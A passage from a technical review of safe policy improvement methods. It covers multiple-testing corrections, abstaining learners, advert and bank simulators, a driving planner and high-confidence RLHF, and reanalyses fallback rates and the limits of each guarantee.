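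In a third synthetic design, used to check for mistakes, the treatment lowered everyone's outcome by 0.25 on average, so the baseline of treating nobody was the best policy. With 2,000 people, a learner that chose the cutoff with the highest estimated gain picked a policy worse than the baseline in more than 80 per cent of runs. Every method with a safety test kept its error rate below δ. Releasing any new policy is a mistake in this design, so at δ = 0.05 these methods fell back to the baseline in more than 95 per cent of runs.

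### Testing several cutoffs at once

CSPI-MT, where MT stands for multiple testing, selects several cutoffs to test because a single choice from a fifth of the data is unstable. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, regardless of its gain. It then considers cutoffs with higher estimated gains, beginning with those whose estimates correlate most closely with the first cutoff's. It adds each one only if, based on the training data, it predicts that every cutoff on the list would still pass the stricter threshold that a longer list requires.

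The method then tests the whole list on the other four fifths of the data. If any cutoffs pass, it releases the one with the highest gain estimated from all the data. Reusing the test data for this choice does not weaken the guarantee, because the thresholds already cover every cutoff on the list.

The size of the correction depends on how similar the cutoffs are. A Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so for two tests at δ = 0.05 it raises the required estimate from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors. But if the baseline treats nobody, policies that treat the top 40 per cent and the top 50 per cent of scores change treatment for mostly the same people, so their estimates have a correlation of about 0.9. Chance errors then tend to affect both tests together, and a threshold of about 1.80 standard errors is enough. CSPI-MT finds such thresholds by simulating 10,000 sets of random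 errors with the same correlations as the estimates.

Cho and colleagues found the largest benefit in the design where the treatment has no average effect on the middle three quarters of people. They recommend multiple testing when the score is only loosely related to the treatment effect and many people barely respond. They describe CSPI as a simpler method that already improves on the older ones.

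### Keeping the baseline where good policies disagree

Sawarni and colleagues handle uncertainty about the candidate differently, by letting the learner abstain on individual people.

1. It sets aside a test set and divides the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value, called the *empirical welfare maximiser*.
3. It keeps every other policy whose estimated value is close enough to the maximiser's that chance could explain the gap.
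4. For each policy it has kept, it builds a version of the maximiser that abstains wherever the two disagree.
5. On the second half, it chooses the best of these versions. An abstention counts as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p.
6. It replaces the abstentions with the baseline's choices and tests the resulting policy against the baseline on the test set.

The algorithm repeats this with increasing bonuses and releases the first policy that passes. The simulations used bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, with δ = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction for five tests gives each test a δ of 0.01, so a candidate needs an estimated gain of 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.645.

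In step 3, the permitted gap between a policy and the maximiser is

(c/κ)·(α² + α√D), where α² = (d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n.

Here n is the number of records, D measures how much the two policies' weighted outcomes differ, d measures the complexity of the policy set, and κ is the experiment's smallest probability of assigning either treatment. The gap narrows as data accumulate, so fewer policies remain and the learner abstains less. The constant c has no fixed value in the theory, although it affects how often the learner abstains.

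The bonus for abstaining, p, determines how often the candidate abstains. Choosing the right treatment for a person beats the average of the two treatments by half the treatment effect, so abstaining is better only where the effect is smaller than 2p in size. In the simulations, effects ranged from −2 to 2, and small effects were the most common. With p = 0.2, an ideal learner would abstain on 36 per cent of people. If the baseline treated nobody, the learner would still keep about 90 per cent of the possible gain, because the people on whom it abstains have little to gain from treatment.

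With the bonus included, the abstaining policy's shortfall from the best available policy shrinks as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of the usual 1/√n. This rate does not directly apply to the released policy, because real people do not receive the bonus and the baseline may do worse than the average of the two treatments.

### Small logs and large logs

Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with the empirical welfare maximiser followed by a single safety test, and with the t-test and concentration-inequality forms of the 2015 method. They varied the noise variance from 0.01 to 1.0 in one set of simulations and the gap between the baseline and the best policy in another. The logs contained data on 200 to 5,000 people. The main text gives 100 repetitions per setting and the appendix gives 500.

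With 500 people or fewer, the welfare maximiser did better than the other methods. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method had the highest improvement rate and the largest average gain among released policies, whatever the gap between the baseline and the best policy. It also continued to detect improvements most often as the noise increased. Its mistake rate was at most 5 per cent across more than 2,000 repetitions.

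The stricter threshold could account for this change in order. Take a baseline that treats nobody, a candidate that is the best possible policy, a noise variance of 1 and half the data in the test set. A normal approximation then gives these fallback rates:

| People in the log | One test | One of five tests, with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48% | 74% |
| 500 | 15% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 7% |
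| 2,000 | under 1% | under 1% |

The correction worsens performance a lot with 500 people or fewer, but only a little with 1,000 or more. The abstaining method also splits its training data in half, so it learns its first policy from fewer records than the welfare maximiser does.

Its advantage on larger logs probably comes from better candidates. If the candidate is the best possible policy, abstaining where effects are small changes the amount of test data needed by less than a tenth. Abstaining helps more when the candidate contains errors, because the learner is most likely to choose the wrong treatment for people to whom good policies assign different treatments.

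If the test uses plain importance weighting, the noise settings differ less than they appear to, since raising the noise variance a hundredfold only doubles the variance of the estimated difference. Weighting multiplies the whole outcome, including the part a regression could predict, and at the lowest noise setting this part accounts for nearly all the variance. A good regression would cut the test data needed at that setting to about an eighth.

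The welfare maximiser also had to pass a safety test in this comparison, so the crossover between 500 and 1,000 people does not show the sample size needed to match an unconstrained learner. In a separate experiment without a safety test, the abstaining policy beat the plain maximiser in most settings, but its score included a bonus of 0.05 for every abstention.

### Whether more candidates reduce fallback

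Whether a longer list of candidates makes up for its stricter tests depends on how reliable the search is and how closely the estimates are correlated. Take the advert example's gain of 0.05 and standard deviation of 0.5, with 400 test records and δ = 0.05. Suppose each candidate has an even chance of having this gain and otherwise has no gain at all. With a Bonferroni correction, the fallback rates are:

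| Candidates | Near-copies of one policy | Different policies, same chance errors | Different policies, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 73% | 61% | 53% |
| 5 | 81% | 64% | 35% |
| 20 | 89% | 79% | 11% |

Adding near-copies of a policy only makes the test harder. Policies that change the treatment of separate groups, such as one for younger people and one for older people, have almost independent errors, so testing more of them helps. Policies that use different cutoffs on a single score overlap heavily, so they are closer to the middle column, where testing two or three is best.

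A correction that allows for correlation considerably lowers the fallback rates in the middle column. If the policies' chance errors are identical, the threshold can stay at 1.645 however many policies are tested. Five different policies then give a fallback rate of 38 per cent instead of 64, and adding near-copies does not raise the rate. This favours the correction in CSPI-MT over the Bonferroni correction that Sawarni and colleagues use, since their five candidates come from the same training data and probably overlap.

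Extra candidates are less useful when the search is reliable. If every candidate had a gain of 0.05, a single test would fall back to the existing policy 36 per cent of the time, and five Bonferroni tests with identical chance errors would do so 63 per cent of the time.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies a method that chooses how many answers a language model should write before keeping the best one. For a fixed list of candidate numbers, the method computes lower bounds on the improvement over the baseline of a single answer. The bounds hold for all the candidates at once, and the method releases the candidate with the highest bound if that bound is above zero. The paper proves that the method matches the best candidate on the list when there is enough data. On smaller samples, it may choose fewer answers than would be best.

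Testing a long list of policies can also compete with splitting the data. In a synthetic experiment, *SNPL* compared testing every available policy on all the data, with a correction for multiple tests, against methods that choose one policy on part of the data and test it on the rest. Treatment was random, there were two yes-or-no outcomes, and δ was 0.1. The table shows solution rates from 300 runs, each accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

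| Method | 500 policies | 1,000 policies | 2,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of data to choose, 75% to test | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| 50% to choose, 50% to test | 40% | 38% | 40% |
| 75% to choose, 25% to test | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Correction over every policy | 63% | 54% | 54% |
| SNPL | 19% | 23% | 20% |

The correction over every policy had the highest solution rate, although with 1,000 or more policies its lead over the best split was within the margin of error. SNPL shortlists policies using the full dataset and adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the list. It can then test the shortlist on the same data with a modest correction. The added noise is meant to help when there are many policies and the gains are small relative to the noise in the data. The gains in this experiment were fairly easy to detect, and SNPL fell back to the existing policy about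 80 per cent of the time.

With 2,500 policies, the correction over every policy released a new policy slightly more often than the best split did, but its average improvement over all runs was lower (0.036 compared with 0.051). Its released policies gained about 0.07 each, while those from the split gained about 0.10. A strict threshold can rule out policies with large but uncertain gains and leave those with smaller, more certain ones, so the method with the lowest fallback rate does not always improve outcomes most.

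## Company data, driving and language models

The marketing experiment of Thomas and colleagues took every trajectory from a simulator fitted to a Fortune 20 company's data, so the algorithm never chose adverts for real visitors to the company's website. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an almost identical simulator, which Adobe fitted to another company's website. It represents a visitor as 31 numbers. At each of 20 steps, the policy picks one of two groups of adverts, the visitor either clicks or doesn't, and the numbers change. If the policy picks both groups equally often, visitors click at about 0.38 per cent of steps, so roughly 93 per cent of trajectories contain no clicks.

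### Adverts on a simulated website

In the Fortune 20 experiment, Thomas and colleagues ran Daedalus2, the incremental version of their 2015 algorithm, in 10 trials with δ = 0.05. The batch size grew from 50 to 100 and then 500 trajectories, and the plot ends at 3,000. The larger batches limited computing time as the log grew to the size required for the concentration inequality. BCa allowed a policy change earliest, followed by the t-test and then the concentration inequality, the same order as in Mountain Car.

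None of the ten trials accepted a policy below the required level, but this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The paper plots mean performance and does not count rejected candidates, so the fallback rate is unknown at every log size.

The other simulator study needed far more data. It tested a single policy, produced by one of Adobe's own learning algorithms, that raised clicks per visitor from 0.0765 to 0.086, a gain of 12 per cent. The table gives the 95 per cent lower bounds from the concentration inequality. "Fresh" trajectories are those the new policy produced in the simulator.

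| Trajectories | Lower bound on clicks per visitor |
|---|---|
| 2 million recorded | 0.077 |
| 5 million recorded | 0.0803 |
| 5 million recorded and 1 million fresh | 0.081 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 0.81, but only 0.081 fits the others.) The bound from 2 million trajectories is just above the baseline. The paper notes that such a small guaranteed gain may not justify the cost of switching policies. A company may therefore keep its baseline even after a candidate passes, and a solution rate would not show this.

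The real website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so 2 million visitors would arrive within a week or two. Recording their trajectories would take longer, because each trajectory can cover 20 visits.

Importance weights account for most of the 2 million. If the company could try the new policy directly, and clicks were roughly independent with a standard deviation of 0.29 per visitor, the same inequality would put the lower bound above the baseline after 10,000 to 35,000 visitors, depending on its truncation threshold. Testing on recorded behaviour therefore took about 60 to 200 times as much data as testing the policy directly would have.

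The same calculation on the million fresh trajectories alone would have given a bound of about 0.085, higher than the 0.081 from all 6 million. Pooling gives every trajectory equal weight, so the noise in the recorded ones widens the margin.

In the Fortune 20 experiment, 3,000 trajectories were enough, probably because its simulator offered much larger gains. With the concentration inequality, 3,000 trajectories would be too few to confirm a gain of 0.0095 clicks, even if they were all fresh. The performance scale in that experiment's plot runs from 0.06 to 0.2, which also suggests a lot of room for improvement. Its algorithm also searched for candidates likely to pass, while the other study had to test the policy it was given. The figure of 3,000 is therefore a poor guide to how much data another advertiser would need.

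Simulated visitors also behave the same way throughout the experiment. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) calls the assumption that behavior doesn't change "typically false", particularly in digital marketing.

### Records from two banks

In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh applied the three bounds to records from two banks' campaigns, without a simulator. The first campaign had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, and the second had twelve offers and 4 million. Both banks had shown random offers to a small share of visitors. The researchers trained policies on the records of targeted visitors and kept the random records for choosing between policies and for the final test. The random records covered about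 20,000 interactions at the first bank (10 per cent) and 250,000 at the second (6 per cent). A company that counts all its records can therefore greatly overestimate how much data it has for a safety test.

On the second bank's data, BCa again gave the most confidence in a given level of performance, followed by the t-test and the concentration inequality.

The experiments also show how much easier it is to test a policy that resembles the recorded one. Each new policy showed its preferred offer with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picked one of the others at random. The recorded policy chose at random among twelve offers, so it showed each with probability 1/12. At ε = 0.1, the ratio for a visit is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 when the logged offer is the preferred one, and the average squared ratio over all visits is 9.7. At ε = 0.5 these figures fall to 6 and 3.3. Theocharous and colleagues found that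 a larger ε made a policy's performance easier to estimate but also made the policy worse, because it was closer to random. Only about 5 per cent of visits were return visits, so ratios from different visits seldom had to be multiplied together.

Each bank supplied only one log, which is enough to compute one set of bounds but not a fallback rate. None of these marketing papers describes releasing a policy on a live website, so they don't report an acceptance rate from live use either.

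Search engines and recommendation systems face a similar problem when clicks are sparse. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a University of Amsterdam dissertation, takes a different approach by deriving a training objective whose solution is guaranteed to do no worse than the ranking policy that collected the clicks, even when feedback is sparse.

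### A driving policy that must beat the current one

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a safety test to decide when a car may change its driving policy. The policy sets acceleration and steering from the positions and speeds of the car and six surrounding vehicles. All the driving, including the stage the paper calls online, took place in a traffic simulator linked to a model of vehicle dynamics.

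In each round, the current policy generates 39 trajectories. The algorithm trains a candidate on 13 of them and tests it on the other 26. It adopts the candidate if the BCa lower bound (at 90 per cent confidence by default) exceeds the current policy's average return on the same test trajectories. If the candidate fails, the current policy generates another 39 trajectories, and the algorithm adds them to the earlier ones and repeats the process.

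Hu and colleagues compared confidence levels of 70, 80 and 90 per cent. Higher levels led to fewer policy changes and steadier improvement. They do not report how many candidates passed or failed, so the fallback rate is unknown here too.

By the end of training, the planner's return was higher than that of PPO, a standard learner with no safety test. The difference was 44.7 per cent when a truck suddenly cut in front of the car and 108.2 per cent when the vehicle ahead braked hard. The cautious method's apparent advantage over the unconstrained one may come partly from having more data, because the published algorithm adds only the training third of each batch to its step count. If the plots use the same count, the planner used three times as much driving data as they show.

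Rescaling returns to lie between −1 and 1, instead of 0 and 1, also weakens the test. Suppose the current policy averages −0.5, and the candidate is so different that all 26 test trajectories have a weight of 0.1. The weighted returns then average −0.05, and the lower bound is only slightly below that. The candidate passes easily, although the data provide almost no evidence about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same current policy would average 0.25 and the candidate's estimate would be 0.025, so the candidate would fail. The problem arises only while the current policy scores below the midpoint of the scale, most likely early in training. The training rule discourages large changes, which should make such extreme weights less common.

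The paper describes the improvement as monotonic, meaning that no update makes the policy worse. Even a correct test at 90 per cent confidence can't guarantee this for long, because each round allows up to a 10 per cent chance of error, and these limits add up to 100 per cent after ten rounds.

### Training a language model with a margin

Chittepu and colleagues applied the Seldonian procedure to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The policy is the language model, the state is the user's prompt, and each whole response is one action. A reward model estimates how helpful a response is, and a cost model estimates how harmful it is. The average cost must not exceed a threshold τ.

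During training, the method maximises reward under a deliberately pessimistic version of this requirement:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, where K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√m.

Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of prompts in the safety test, and t and t′ are percentiles of Student's distribution, both about 1.3 at δ = 0.1. The multipliers 4 and 2 are settings that worked well in practice.

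For the safety test, the trained candidate writes a response to each held-out prompt and the cost model scores it. The algorithm releases the candidate if

average cost + t′ × (standard deviation of cost) / √m ≤ τ,

and otherwise returns NSF.

The training constraint is much stricter than the test. With 4,000 test prompts, a candidate passes if its measured average cost is at least 0.02 standard deviations below τ. Chittepu and colleagues used batches of 32 responses on each of four processors, so B could be 32 or 128, which makes K about 0.97 or 0.50. The training constraint therefore requires a gap 25 to 50 times as large as the test does. If a candidate has even the smaller of these training gaps on new prompts, about 60 test prompts would be enough for a pass rate above 99 per cent.

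This margin also avoids the plateau seen in the regression tutorial. Most of K comes from the batch size, which does not depend on the size of the dataset, so the candidate does not move closer to the threshold as data accumulate. For 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test prompts, the batch term should raise the eventual solution rate from the roughly 89 per cent given by the levelling-off formula to close to 100 per cent, provided that the model can reach the stricter target.

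### Testing fresh responses

The language-model test needs no importance weights, because the candidate generates the responses itself. A test on recorded responses would have to multiply together one ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). Even if the average squared ratio per token were only 1.05, the average squared weight for a 200-token response would be about 17,000. The amount of test data needed would grow roughly in proportion to that average.

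Fresh tests are easy to run here because the cost model can score any response without a user seeing it. A website can't test adverts this way because it needs real visitors to click on them. It could test new policies on simulated visitors, but the guarantee would then cover only the simulator. Similarly, the language-model guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, not actual harm.

To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with the smallest model, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each trial used 1,000 training samples, drawn with replacement from the original dataset. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and were safe on a large held-out dataset. The observed fallback rate was therefore zero, but with 30 trials the true rate could be as high as about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same upper limit applies to the failure rate, so 30 trials are barely enough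 to show that it is below δ.

Even that limit covers only the variation from resampling the prompts. All the trials came from one original dataset, and none used a cost model trained on other people's judgements. The figure of 1,000 may also understate the data involved. An appendix gives the size of the safety set as 4,000, and if that applies to these trials, the test used four times as many prompts as the training.

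A second experiment varied the threshold and ran one trial at each value. It used a 3-billion-parameter model, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 test prompts. The comparison method was Safe RLHF, which limits average cost during training but adds no margin and runs no safety test afterwards.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the threshold | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
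| High-confidence method met the threshold | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These entries show whether each trained model met the threshold on a large held-out dataset, not whether the high-confidence candidates passed the safety test, so they can't be read as a solution rate of 100 per cent. With only one trial per threshold, the two failures of Safe RLHF are also weak evidence of how often it would fail.

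Neither experiment reports any NSF. The fallback rate must rise at some point, because a strict enough threshold is impossible to meet, but the published results do not show where. They also do not include training sets smaller than 1,000.

The margin did not appear to make the models less helpful. When the language model GPT-4o mini compared responses to 100 new prompts, it rated the high-confidence model more helpful than Safe RLHF in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. On harmlessness, the high-confidence model won 46 comparisons and lost 29. The paper describes a new optimisation method only for its own algorithm, so some of this advantage may come from that method rather than the safety constraint. The comparison also covers only one amount of training data. It suggests that the high-confidence method had caught up with Safe RLHF by that amount, but doesn't show how much data it needed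 to do so.

### What a low cost score certifies

The threshold of zero has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, and the predicted probability that people will judge one response more harmful than another depends only on the difference between their costs. Costs of 3 and 1 give the same probability, 88 per cent, as costs of 103 and 101. Adding 100 to every cost would fit the judgements equally well, but it could turn a pass at τ = 0 into a failure. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but the high-confidence version leaves these out. A user would have to check some responses by hand to learn what a given threshold means.

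The guarantee also applies to the average cost over a fixed mix of prompts. Suppose a model's responses receive a cost score of −1 on 99 prompts in 100 and +5 on the other one. The average is −0.94, so the model passes at τ = 0 even though one response in 100 is harmful. If users sent the difficult kind of prompt 20 times as often, the average would rise to +0.2 and the model would fail. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts may change after release, for example when users rephrase requests to evade detection, and leave this problem to later work.

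Later papers address parts of the problem, but none of those discussed here reports an acceptance rate from live use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, still lists how to certify safe deployment under uncertainty as an open question.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of averages by replacing the limit on average cost with *first-order stochastic dominance* over a reference model. For every cost level, the new model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed it. In the example, if the reference model never produced a response with a cost of +5, the new model would fail this requirement, however low its average cost.

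Turning this requirement into a held-out safety test would make fallback much more common. At very high cost levels, both models have almost no chance of exceeding the level, so the difference between them is close to zero, too small to exceed any margin for error. A test that required proof at every level would therefore return NSF however many prompts it used, unless the user allowed a small tolerance.
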